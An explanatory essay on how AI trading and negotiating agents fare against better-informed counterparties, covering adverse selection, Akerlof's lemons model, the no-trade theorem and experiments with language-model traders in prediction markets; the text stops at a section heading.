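# How AI trading and negotiating agents should deal with counterparties that know more than they do

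## What it means to trade with someone who knows more

An AI agent that trades or negotiates acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money is at stake. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, and may be a person or another agent. The two sides rarely know the same things, and economists have studied the effects of this since at least 1970.

Suppose a student asks her agent to buy a used laptop from an owner who also has an agent. About half of all laptops of this model come from a batch with a failing main board, and they look the same from outside as sound ones. A sound laptop is worth $600 to the student, but a faulty one is worth only $200 because she would have to pay for the repair. The owner would accept no less than $450 for a sound laptop, but would sell a faulty one for as little as $100.

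A reservation price is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. If both agents know that the laptop is sound, the student's reservation price is $600 and the owner's is $450. A sale then creates a surplus of $150, the buyer's value minus the seller's. The price determines how the two sides split the surplus but not its size. At $525, each gains $75.

### Three advantages the seller's agent may have

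The seller's agent may know the laptop's condition, perhaps because the owner has mentioned sudden shutdowns. Condition is a matter of common value, meaning that it affects what the item is worth to both sides, so what one side knows about it bears on the other's valuation. If the student's agent pays $525 for a laptop it believes is sound and the laptop is faulty, the student loses $325.

Or the seller's agent may know the most the student will pay. Her $600 limit is a private value, meaning that it depends on her coursework and her deadline, and nothing the owner knows about the laptop would change it. Even if the laptop is sound and everyone knows it, a seller's agent that has learned her limit can ask for $595 and refuse to go lower, which leaves her with a gain of $5.

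If the owner's agent didn't know the student's limit, it would have to guess. Suppose it thinks the limit is equally likely to be $540 or $600. Asking $540 earns the owner a sure $90 above the $450 minimum. Asking $600 earns $150 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $75 on average. Asking $540 is better, so the student, who would have paid $600, keeps $60. Economists call that $60 her information rent, the part of the surplus a party keeps because the other side lacks its information.

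The seller's agent may also have no extra information and just be better at negotiating. Both agents have read the same repair report, and neither knows the other's limit. The seller's agent opens high, concedes slowly and closes at $570, so the student gains $30, when an evenly matched agent might have got her $75. This is a capability gap, a difference in reasoning or negotiating skill rather than in what the agents have been told.

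To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether the student would change her mind about what the laptop is worth to her if she learned everything the seller's agent knows. Learning about the shutdowns would change her valuation a great deal. She would be annoyed to learn that the other side had discovered her limit, but the laptop would still be worth $600 to her.

### When acceptance is bad news

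Suppose the student's agent cannot find out the laptop's condition and reasons from the average. Half the laptops are worth $600 to her and half are worth $200, for an average of $400, so the agent offers $390 and expects to gain $10. An owner with a sound laptop turns this down because it is below $450, but an owner with a faulty one accepts, so every time the offer succeeds, the student pays $390 for a laptop worth $200 to her.

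This is adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed counterparties to accept only the offers that are bad for whoever made them. Raising her offer does not help the buyer. At $450 both kinds of owner accept, but the average laptop is still worth $400 to her, so she loses $50 on average. The only offers that buy a laptop without risking a loss are between $100 and $200, and only owners of faulty laptops accept them. The sound laptops go unsold, even though trading each one would create $150 of surplus.

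*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic version of this argument, using the example of used cars. In its model, every car is worth half as much again to a buyer as to its owner, so every car should be sold. With the model's quality scale converted to dollars, owners' valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, with an average of $1,000. If the price is $1,000, owners who value their cars at more than that withdraw. The remaining cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer. But if the price drops to $750, more owners withdraw, the average falls to $375, and the remaining cars are worth only about $563 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners, and so only three quarters of *p* to a buyer. As a result, no car sells, and an average surplus of $500 a car is lost.

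Akerlof said he chose cars because they are easy to picture, and his model does not describe any real car market. Whether the market collapses completely also depends on the numbers. If only one laptop in five had the fault, the average laptop would be worth $520 to the student. She could offer $450, which every owner would accept, and gain $70 on average. At that price, she would break even if 37.5% of the laptops were faulty. Her agent's estimate of the fault rate therefore matters more than its skill at haggling, at least until it can get the laptop inspected.

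Akerlof mainly applied his argument to health insurance. As premiums rise, the people who still buy are increasingly those who expect to need treatment, which pushes costs up again. He cited a 1956 American survey in which hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but 31% of those over 65. The drop fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because group insurance was the most common kind and, as he noted, usually came with a job, so retirement alone would explain some of the difference.

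He also concluded that sellers who pass off bad goods as good not only take money from their victims but also prevent honest sales. An agent that refuses every doubtful laptop avoids being cheated, but it also misses good laptops from honest sellers.

### Traders who deal with all comers

The student's agent makes one purchase, whereas a market maker posts a price to buy and a price to sell and trades with whoever accepts, so it constantly faces adverse selection. For example, a dealer might buy any laptop of this model untested for $380 (the bid) and sell one untested for $420 (the ask). The $40 gap is the bid-ask spread. For simplicity, assume that a sound laptop is worth $600 to the dealer as well, and a faulty one $200.

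Some sellers are uninformed traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to private knowledge of the value. One is moving abroad and needs cash. Her laptop is as likely to be sound as faulty, so it is worth $400 on average. The dealer pays her $380 and gains $20 on average. Another seller is an informed trader, who knows something about the value that the price does not yet reflect. He can tell from the serial number that his laptop came from the bad batch. The dealer pays him $380 for a laptop worth $200 and loses $180.

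The dealer's gains from nine uninformed sellers exactly offset the loss to one informed seller. If more than one in ten sellers is informed, the dealer has to lower the bid or lose money. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom turned this reasoning into a general theory of the spread in 1985. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) points out that uninformed traders are necessary in such theories, because without them the market can fail altogether.

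Galanis cites work by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), which found that informed traders were a small minority in real prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. Only that minority earned the profits expected of an informed trader. A market maker can tolerate a small number of informed traders, but the finding is less comforting for an ordinary participant's agent, which is probably not one of them.

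### Why the defences differ

The student can lose money on the trade if the seller knows more about the laptop's condition, so the agent has to protect against this before it commits. It can consider what the seller's acceptance would imply about the laptop, and bid lower or not at all. It can pay for an inspection. It can also ask the seller to carry the risk. If the seller credibly promises to refund $400 if the main board turns out to be faulty, the student ends up with $600 of value either way, and $525 is a reasonable price again.

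Knowing the student's limit doesn't let a counterparty do this kind of damage. So long as her agent refuses anything above $600, and the laptop is what it seems, the worst possible deal leaves her no worse off than before. Walking away would now lose her a real gain, even if only $5. Her agent can do better by keeping the limit secret and having another seller to turn to. If another seller offers an equally good laptop for $540, she should pay at most $540 here, and a counterparty that has learned about the $600 limit can do little with it.

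A capability gap is harder to classify. It usually leaves the weaker side with a smaller share of the surplus, as a leaked limit does, but a weak agent can also agree to a deal that it has enough facts to know will lose money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between large language models, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. With the weakest class of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one of the parties. The figure was 0.6% for the middle class of models and zero for the providers' best models. The prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas, so the losses seem to come more from miscalculation than from missing information.

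A few lines of ordinary code can prevent that by comparing each contract with the principal's reservation price before the agent signs. Liang and Xu treat such a check as necessary for weaker models. The check would not have stopped the student's agent from paying $570 when $525 was possible. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an office marketplace with agents on both sides, tested whether stronger models do better in that kind of negotiation.

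The three advantages overlap in practice, because a skilled agent can infer information that nobody gave it. Suppose the student's agent offers $400, then $500, then $550, then $575. Each step is half the size of the one before, so an observant counterparty can work out that the offers are approaching $600, the student's limit. An agent that faces a better reasoner should therefore choose its concessions by a method that does not depend on its limit. A strong buyer's agent can also draw inferences about the seller, for instance by noticing that an owner who says the laptop runs perfectly refuses to send a diagnostic log.

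### Agents already in use

Agents of this kind are already trading with real money. On May 27, 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents, which can buy and sell shares from a separate account and shop with a virtual credit card. In one of the company's examples, an agent is told to buy a new sneaker once it drops below $300. That limit is a reservation price. The agent can reach only the money in its own account, which caps the total loss but doesn't make any single trade a good one. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

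Robinhood (2026) reported that by September 29 customers had opened more than 150,000 such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, counting all tool uses, not just trades. The company also announced agents built into its app, which by default need the customer's approval for each trade. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience in the millions.

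A share is worth about the same to anyone who holds it, so these agents mainly face the common-value problem, in which the seller may know something about the company that they don't. Another concern is who can see the customer's plans. Robinhood warns that account data shared with an outside AI provider falls under that provider's terms.

In 2021 Walmart tested a procurement chatbot from the firm Pactum on 89 suppliers in Canada. The chatbot sought better payment schedules and offered concessions on Walmart's right to terminate contracts. *Chatbot Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that it closed deals with 64% of the suppliers and saved Walmart 1.5% on average. By late 2022, after Walmart had extended the scheme to other countries, those figures had risen to 68% and 3%. Because they cover only Walmart's savings, they don't show how much of the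 gain was new surplus and how much came from the suppliers, although 83% of the pilot suppliers that closed a deal spoke well of the process.

The suppliers' goods included shopping carts and similar items, whose quality a large retailer can judge. In such talks, each side probably hides how much it cares about early payment or a secure contract, which is a matter of private value. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart's AI settles replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. The vendor Pactum, on its own customer page, *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, lists Walmart among more than 50 large firms that run $55 billion of spending through its software.

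Walmart now also deals with AI agents as a seller. Its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, published on October 21, 2026, introduced agent profiles, a gateway and terms for the AI assistants that shop for its customers.

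## Deciding whether to accept an offered trade

Suppose a prediction market contract pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An agent puts the chance of the event at 60%, and a stranger offers to sell it the contract for $0.50. By the agent's estimate, the contract is worth $0.60, so buying it would gain $0.10 on average. But the agent made that estimate before it knew anyone wanted to sell at this price, and the offer may itself be evidence about the event.

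### How far an offer should move the estimate

Let *q* be the probability that the seller already knows the outcome. A seller who knows will sell only if the event is not going to happen, since otherwise he would be giving up a dollar for 50 cents. A seller who doesn't know, and perhaps needs cash, makes the offer regardless. So if the event isn't going to happen, the agent is certain to get the offer. If it is going to happen, the agent gets the offer only from an uninformed seller, with probability 1 − *q*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

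updated estimate = 0.6(1 − *q*) / [0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4] = 0.6(1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.6*q*)

Suppose there are 150 potential sellers, a third of whom know the outcome. The event happens in 90 cases, but in 30 of those the seller knows it will and doesn't offer the contract, leaving 60 offers. In the 60 cases where the event doesn't happen, every seller makes the offer. The agent therefore sees 120 offers, half of which pay out, so a contract that pays $1 is worth exactly its 50-cent price. The agent should buy if *q*, the share of sellers who know the outcome, is below one third. When *q* is 10%, the updated probability of a payout is 57% and the agent gains about 7 cents a contract on average. When *q* is 50%, the probability falls to 43% and the agent loses about 7 cents.

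For any estimate *p* and price *c*, the trade is worth taking if *q* is no more than (*p* − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*)]. At 55 cents the agent can tolerate a *q* of only 19%, and at 40 cents it can tolerate 56%. But *q* may itself be higher at the lower price, because someone who knows that the contract is worthless is happy to get 40 cents for it, whereas someone who needs cash would look for a better price first. The agent therefore has to estimate *q* again for each price.

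Informed sellers are rarely certain. If the informed seller acts on a tip that is right 80% of the time, the agent can accept the offer if *q* is at most one half. In every version, the decision depends on how likely the offer would be if the event were going to happen, compared with how likely it would be if it weren't. With an estimate of 60% and a price of 50 cents, the first probability has to be at least two thirds of the second for the agent to accept.

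An agent can't look up *q*, but the type of event gives some indication of it. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, an American prediction market. They found more informed trading in contracts about a single person or company than in contracts about economic statistics, market indices or asset prices. In one case, the contract was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. A relative had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bet that he would stay away. The price of a YES contract fell from about 70 cents to 30. Anyone who bought YES at 50 cents as it fell, because it looked cheap, lost all 50 cents.

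### The size of the bet and the choice of terms

The formula has no term for the number of contracts, but size affects *q*. A seller who knows the answer wants to sell as many as he can, while a seller who needs cash usually has only a few. Suppose one potential seller in ten is informed. Informed sellers deal in lots of 1,000 contracts 80% of the time and lots of 10 otherwise, while uninformed sellers deal in lots of 1,000 only 10% of the time. Then 47% of those who deal in large lots are informed, so the agent should lower its estimate to 44% when it sees a large offer. Buying 1,000 contracts at 50 cents would lose $57 on average. Only about 2% of those who deal in small lots are informed, so the estimate stays at 59% and the agent should buy. The agent also needs a wider margin on the large lot if losing $500 would hurt its principal.

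Tiny offers carry little information because whoever makes them risks almost nothing. If an agent cut its estimate sharply whenever someone offered to bet a nickel against it, a rival could mislead the agent for almost no money. The agent can turn down a doubtful bet without adopting the other side's view in its other decisions.

The risk of buying from a seller also depends on who picks the event. Say a seller knows the outcome of one event in ten. If the agent picks an event at random and asks for a price, *q* is 10% and the 50-cent contract is still a good purchase. If the seller picks the event, he can choose one whose outcome he knows, so *q* is close to 1 and the contract is almost worthless.

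On Kalshi, one trader (the maker) posts an offer that fixes the side, price and quantity, and another (the taker) accepts it. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined more than 300,000 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that makers earned higher returns than takers. They attribute this mostly to overconfident buyers, with takers holding more extreme beliefs and paying more to be sure of getting the contract. An agent that accepts posted offers therefore has reason to doubt its own estimate, but the finding doesn't show that makers had inside knowledge.

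An offer can be bad news even when the seller knows nothing, because other buyers may have turned it down. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025) models a seller who visits buyers one at a time, in random order, until one accepts. No buyer knows how many have already refused. Suppose the seller is offering a contract that is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing, and three agents each research it. The research is favourable 80% of the time if the contract will pay and 40% of the time if it won't, and each agent buys if its own research is favourable. An agent that considers only its research puts the chance of payment at 67%. But a bad contract is more likely to be refused and so to reach the next agent, which lowers the chance to 56%. At a price of 60 cents, an apparent gain of 7 cents becomes a loss of 4. The winner's curse in auctions comes from a similar mistake,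 where the winner ignores what the other bidders' lower bids imply.

Akkar also finds that giving every buyer better information can reduce total surplus. If the extra information leads buyers to accept offers they would otherwise have refused, it does harm unless a buyer would be right to trade even after all the others had refused.

### Why trade on information alone should vanish

So far only the buyer has drawn inferences. Once the seller does too, a theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) becomes relevant. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities (priors), and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those revised probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

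To prove this, we sort all the situations consistent with what is common knowledge into the groups that the first person can tell apart. Her probability for the event is the same in every group, so it is also the average over all of them. The second person's probability is likewise an average over the same situations. Since both started with the same priors, the two probabilities must be equal.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are two thirds and one third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. But three heads in four tosses would also give two thirds. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, and they have to keep announcing revised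 probabilities until they agree. A trading agent has the same difficulty with a quoted price, because it can't tell from the price how much evidence the quote is based on.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied Aumann's idea to markets. Their no-trade theorem assumes that traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral, and that before any private information arrives they have already made every exchange that would benefit them all. It also assumes that they agree on how likely a given signal is in a given state of the world. When a trade is proposed, it must be common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it. Under these assumptions, private information can't create a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all.

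In the paper's example, two traders, here called Ann and Ben, consider an even bet. Ben pays Ann $1 if the answer to some question is yes, and Ann pays Ben $1 if it is no. The table shows how often each combination occurs in 100 cases and what each trader can tell about the situation.

| Situation | Yes | No | Ann knows it is | Ben knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
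| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the situation is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, where yes occurs in 20 cases out of 30, so she likes the bet. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, where no occurs in 20 cases out of 30, so he likes it too. Ann might also consider what she can infer from Ben's acceptance. If he considers only his own information, he would accept in both 3 and 4, so she learns nothing from it and still bets.

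The bet fails when both reason all the way through. In situation 1, Ben knows that yes is likely and refuses. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the situation must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". She also refuses in 5, where no is likely. Ben can work this out, so if he sees "4 or 5" and Ann accepts, he knows it must be 4, which is bad for him, and he refuses. Both would accept only in situation 3, where the bet is a fair coin toss, and anyone who even slightly dislikes risk turns that down.

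A bet only moves money from one side to the other, so if it is good for Ben, it is bad for Ann. Milton Harris named the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's line about refusing to join any club that would accept him. Milgrom and Stokey show that if the market reopens after the news, prices can still change without any trade, and the change can reveal the traders' combined information. They also acknowledge that if nobody can profit from information, it is unclear why anyone would gather it or how it would get into prices.

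### What brings trade back

People do trade, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice. Often both sides can gain from the exchange itself, as with the laptop, which the student needs and its owner doesn't. A need for insurance can also create a gain. Suppose the contract pays $1 if August is wet, and the seller makes umbrellas. If she sells it for 50 cents, she keeps that money in a dry August, when business is poor, and pays out the $1 in a wet one, when she can afford it. She may be glad to sell at that price even if she agrees that the chance of a wet August is 60%.

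Traders may also hold different beliefs that no exchange of information would reconcile. To escape the theorem, they have to disagree about what the new information means. If they disagree only about the event, they will already have bet on it before the private information arrives. Morris (2009) gives an example in *Trade and Information*, a lecture on the theorem. Ann gets a tip about which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. She thinks such tips are right three times in four, and Ben thinks two times in three. They agree that he will pay her $24 if her prediction is right and that she will pay him $60 if it is wrong. Ann expects to gain $3 on average. Ben expects to pay $16 and receive $20, for a gain of $4 (the lecture has $2, which seems to be a slip). Both are willing to bet, though at least one must be wrong about how reliable the tips are. Morris argues that there is too much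 trading in financial markets to explain without differences in belief.

Others trade by mistake. In *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) let 86 Princeton students trade an item that was worth the same to buyer and seller. Its value depended on two numbers, and each side saw only one of them. In theory they should never have traded, but they did in 17% to 32% of cases, depending on the rules. The sellers set the price and mostly lost. In one version, where the value was the average of the two numbers, sellers would have gained about 14 points per trade if every buyer had accepted. But buyers accepted mainly when their own number was high, so sellers lost about 5 points per trade on the trades that took place.

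In one experiment, sellers didn't clearly improve over 20 rounds. But in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) found that people who couldn't reach the no-trade result by reasoning approached it as they gained experience in a market. The two experiments used different trading rules, which may explain why their results differed.

Magnani and Oprea (2026) studied why people make this mistake in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*. Pairs of people each held an object of uncertain value, received a noisy signal, and decided whether to pay a small cost to swap. None should have wanted to, but 66% did. In versions of the task where only random error could cause trading, the figure was 10% to 20%. The researchers estimate that between 33% and 54% of people ignored what the other side's willingness to trade implied. Overconfidence did not explain the trading,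 and people who scored well on cognitive tests traded more than the rest. Good general reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a trader will make this inference. Researchers have since begun to test this with AI traders.

A market with informed traders can still be worth entering if other traders make large enough mistakes. Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers on Kalshi overpaid for YES contracts about individual people and companies by enough to cover what makers lost to informed traders.

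### Heicklen's argument and the objections to it

In a 2024 blog post, *Conditional on Getting to Trade, Your Trade Wasn't All That Great*, former professional trader Ricki Heicklen applied this reasoning beyond financial markets. If a restaurant has a free table at dinnertime when its neighbours are full, other diners may know something about the food. In a financial example, a company's shares will be worth $100 if a merger goes through and nothing if it fails. A trader who puts the chance at 80% offers to sell a share at $81, expecting to make $1. But whoever buys at $81 presumably thinks the chance is higher. If the buyer's view moves the trader's estimate to 82.5%, the trader now expects to lose $1.50 on the sale.

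Readers objected that most of what people buy, such as groceries, leaves them much better off. Some added that several of Heicklen's examples involve no hidden information, so they aren't adverse selection as economists use the term. Heicklen revised the post and renamed it *Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection*, explaining that the first title had led people to think she believed trades can't benefit both sides. She claims that a trade is worse than it looked before the other side agreed to it, but it can still be a good trade.

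The break-even calculation explains the milk example. The store offers milk to everyone at the same price, so the offer is about equally likely whether the purchase is good or bad for this shopper, and it should hardly change her estimate. Her gain is also large compared with any correction to that estimate. A trading agent that buys shares or event contracts has neither protection. These assets are worth about the same to everyone, and the agent's expected gain may be a few cents, which a small correction can wipe out.

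### Asking what the other side gains

Before accepting a trade, an agent can check whether it can identify a reason for the other side to trade besides profiting from the agent's mistake. Someone selling a used laptop gets cash for a machine she no longer uses, and an umbrella maker who buys a weather contract gets protection against a dry summer. A stranger who offers 1,000 contracts on whether a celebrity will attend a football game has no obvious gain except the agent's money.

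The counterparty's reason for trading also has to fit the terms. A seller's need for cash doesn't explain why he would accept 50 cents from this agent when other buyers are openly bidding 55. The agent also has to be able to check the reason, since an informed seller can easily lie about moving abroad.

An agent that can't name what the other side gains from a trade may still be right to accept it, because the other side may be making a mistake. In 2001 the investor Michael Burry kept buying shares in the software company Avant! while others sold them down to $2 after its managers were convicted. He had studied the company closely and concluded that it would survive without those managers, and a buyer later paid $22 a share. An agent making this sort of bet needs to be able to say what it knows that the other side doesn't.

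## How well AI traders learn from other traders' actions

To decide whether to accept an offer, an agent has to work out what the other side's behaviour implies. In January 2026, Galanis, an economist at Durham University, tested whether language models can do this. He put three AI traders into a small prediction market and split the information needed to be certain of the answer among them. Each had to learn what the others knew mainly by watching the price. In half of the markets, they could also post messages, which might be lies.

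### Three traders and a pricing rule

The traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts: whether sales had passed 1 million in country A, in country B and in country C. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false, and all the traders knew how the facts determined the answer. Each trader started with £1,000, and they took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds.

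The traders dealt with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and raises it as traders buy. A YES share pays £1 if the answer is yes. With Galanis's settings, a trader who moves the price of YES from *p* to *r* gains 100 × ln(*r*/*p*) pounds if the answer is yes and 100 × ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)] pounds if it is no. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative result is a loss.

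Under this rule, a trader who cares only about the current round does best by moving the price to his own estimate of the probability. Suppose he thinks yes is 75% likely and the price is 0.50. If he buys until the price is 0.75, he expects to gain about £13. If he keeps buying until it is 0.90, his expected gain falls to about £4. The next trader can therefore infer his estimate from the price he leaves.

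### What each price gives away

In the easy version, the answer is yes if at least two of the three facts A, B and C are true, and all three are. The first trader learns that A is true. The answer is then yes unless B and C are both false, so he moves the price to 0.75.

The second trader learns that B is true. He can also infer from the price of 0.75 that A is true, because the first trader would have set the price at 0.25 if A were false. Knowing that both facts are true, he buys until the price is almost 1, which earns him £29. If he had considered only B, he would also have estimated 75% and left the price alone.

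In the hard version, the answer is yes only if all three facts are true, which they are. The first trader sees that A is true and sets the price at 0.25. The second infers that A is true, because otherwise the price would be zero, and moves the price to 0.50. The third infers from 0.50 that A and B are both true, and moves the price to 1. If the price started at 0.50, the first trader loses £69 despite reasoning correctly, so a single loss is poor evidence that an agent reasoned badly. The medium version has the same rule, but C is false, so the third trader knows the answer is no without looking at the price.

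In the hardest version, the answer is yes if exactly two of three facts, A, B and C, are true. All three are true, so the answer is no, but each trader knows only two of them. The first trader knows that B and C are true but not whether A is, so it sets the price at 0.50. The second knows that A and C are true but not whether B is, so it leaves the price at 0.50.

The third trader sees that A and B are true and needs to know whether C is true. If C were false, the second trader would have seen that A was true and C was false. He would also have known that B was true, because if B and C had both been false, the first trader would have known that the answer was no and set the price at zero. So the second trader would have counted exactly two true facts and bought until the price reached 1. The price didn't move, so C must be true, and the third trader should sell until the price is zero.

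This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see each other's dirty faces but not their own. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

### How often the market found the answer

The first wave had 1,772 markets, with eight models in twelve teams. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a local computer, to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the median market, the final price implied a probability for the right answer of almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.5 in the hardest. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models.

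The table gives the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth, within 0.1 of 0.5, or more than 0.9 from the truth. The rest ended in between.

| Version | Right, January | Right, April | Near 0.5, January | Near 0.5, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 81% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
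| Hard | 44% | 51% | 8% | 8% | 26% | 19% |
| Hardest | 19% | 17% | 38% | 66% | 30% | 10% |

The January medians don't show some bad failures. In the medium version, the median market was almost perfect, but 15% of markets ended close to the wrong answer. Some of the successes are also doubtful. The weakest teams' prices drifted towards about 0.75 both in the hard version, where the correct answer was 1, and in the hardest, where it was 0, so these teams probably weren't inferring much in either.

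In the hardest version, the April models found the answer no more often than the January models, but they were confidently wrong much less often. Two thirds of the April models' markets ended near 0.5. The four most capable January teams already had similar results, with 56% of their markets near 0.5 and 9% confidently wrong. A trader that can't work out the answer is right to leave the price at 0.5, which avoids a loss but forgoes the £69 it could have earned by selling until the price reached zero.

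The April models were less cautious in the hard version, where 19% of their markets ended confidently wrong, slightly more than the 16% for the best January teams. Stronger models released since then may do better.

The AI traders seem to have had a similar limit to people in how many steps they could reason about what others think. Galanis compares the results with experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps. Kneeland (2015), which he cites, estimated that 44% of people could reason to the third level and 22% to the fourth.

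### What didn't help

Galanis told some traders to maximise their profit over all their remaining rounds, and others to consider only the current one. He also varied the number of rounds and whether traders could post messages. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. In theory, they shouldn't matter to fully rational traders, who would find the answer anyway. But these traders often failed to find it, so they had room to improve.

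Some of the null results are stronger than others. The experiment was large enough to detect a modest average effect of messages. But in the hard version, its test of the strategic instructions could have missed even an effect large enough to eliminate all of the typical market's errors.

The traders could have solved every version immediately by sending honest messages, but they mostly withheld their information. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. A trader loses nothing by revealing what he knows after his last trade, yet the first and second traders were hardly more open then. Openness rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where the third trader still had trades to make after rounds 3 and 6. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, so the agents may have been reacting to the familiar numbers instead of planning ahead.

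In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders what he had learned from the first, including which positions were most profitable and how capable their own model was compared with their rivals. Accuracy didn't improve, and the traders withheld information or lied more often. This feedback was general, so an agent that reviewed its own past trades one by one might learn more.

### Who made money

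Traders in the first wave lost an average of £46 per market, whereas traders who reasoned perfectly would have gained £25. They all traded with the market maker's formula, so their combined profit depended only on the starting and final prices. When the final price was further from the truth than the starting price, the traders together lost money to the market maker. Of the eight models, only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit on average.

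More capable models did better than their rivals in the same market. Galanis measured capability with a general index of reasoning, mathematics and coding, on which the models scored between 7 and 46. Each extra point in a trader's score raised its profit by about £14, while each extra point in the group's average score lowered it by about £11. A trader who scored ten points more than a rival in the same market would therefore earn about £141 more. But only four of the twelve teams mixed different models, and in those teams each model always traded in the same position, so this estimate comes from few comparisons.

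Traders' profits also depended on the order in which they traded. After adjusting for other factors, the third trader gained about £20, while the first lost £58 and the second lost £100. In theory, the third trader should earn the most, because he sees two other trades before making his own.

Galanis cites similar evidence from another kind of market. Saxena and colleagues (2026) had language models trade in simulated asset markets and found that advanced models adapted to less sophisticated traders and exploited them.

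### Trading with real money

In a real market, nobody tells the agent how other traders' information is related to the answer. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, consult its notes and trade. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

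A shorter trial could have given a very different impression. On February 6, an early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in one session when several related bets went wrong together, and it finished the trial down 20%.

From February 9, the same models also had real money to trade on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they lost only 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a 22.6% loss on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but that figure fits poorly with their other results. The Kalshi accounts were already down 13.8% on average by February 14 and finished down 24%, so they lost about 12% of their remaining money in the last three weeks or so.

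On Kalshi the models chose from a fixed list of market series, while on Polymarket they could search the whole site. They also traded less on Polymarket, making at most 155 trades each, compared with between 129 and 886 on Kalshi over the longer period. Grok 4.1 Fast made no Polymarket trades, and its return of zero is included in the average. The smaller losses on Polymarket could reflect better choices of market, better prices or simply less trading.

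### Other explanations for the losses

The models' losses on Kalshi don't show that better-informed traders took their money. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather, so the contest was largely a test of weather forecasting, and a model that forecasts badly can lose to people who know no more than the public forecast. The share of settled bets that made money ranged from 15% to 52%.

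Trading costs could account for much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that spreads in prediction markets are often 2 to 5 cents. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for accepting a posted offer as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. If the bid is 48 cents and the ask is 52, an agent that buys and later sells at those prices loses 4 cents to the spread and about 3.5 cents in fees, which is 14% of what it paid. The models in *Prediction Arena* closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome was known, so they often paid trading costs both when opening a position and when closing it.

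Arora and Malpani also show how much an agent can lose when no counterparty reacts to it. They replayed recorded Kalshi data from four events. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, lost 2.77% of its money, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. The model lost more mainly because it bought and sold 25 times as many contracts. It lost about 5 cents per contract, and the random program lost about 6.

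Human traders lose money too. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis in which more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the November 2026 elections.

Researchers could test whether informed counterparties caused an agent's losses by checking how the price moved shortly after each trade. If it regularly fell after the agent bought and rose after it sold, the traders on the other side probably knew something the agent didn't. Spreads and fees would also cost the agent money, but they wouldn't produce that pattern.

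### Some agents that made a profit

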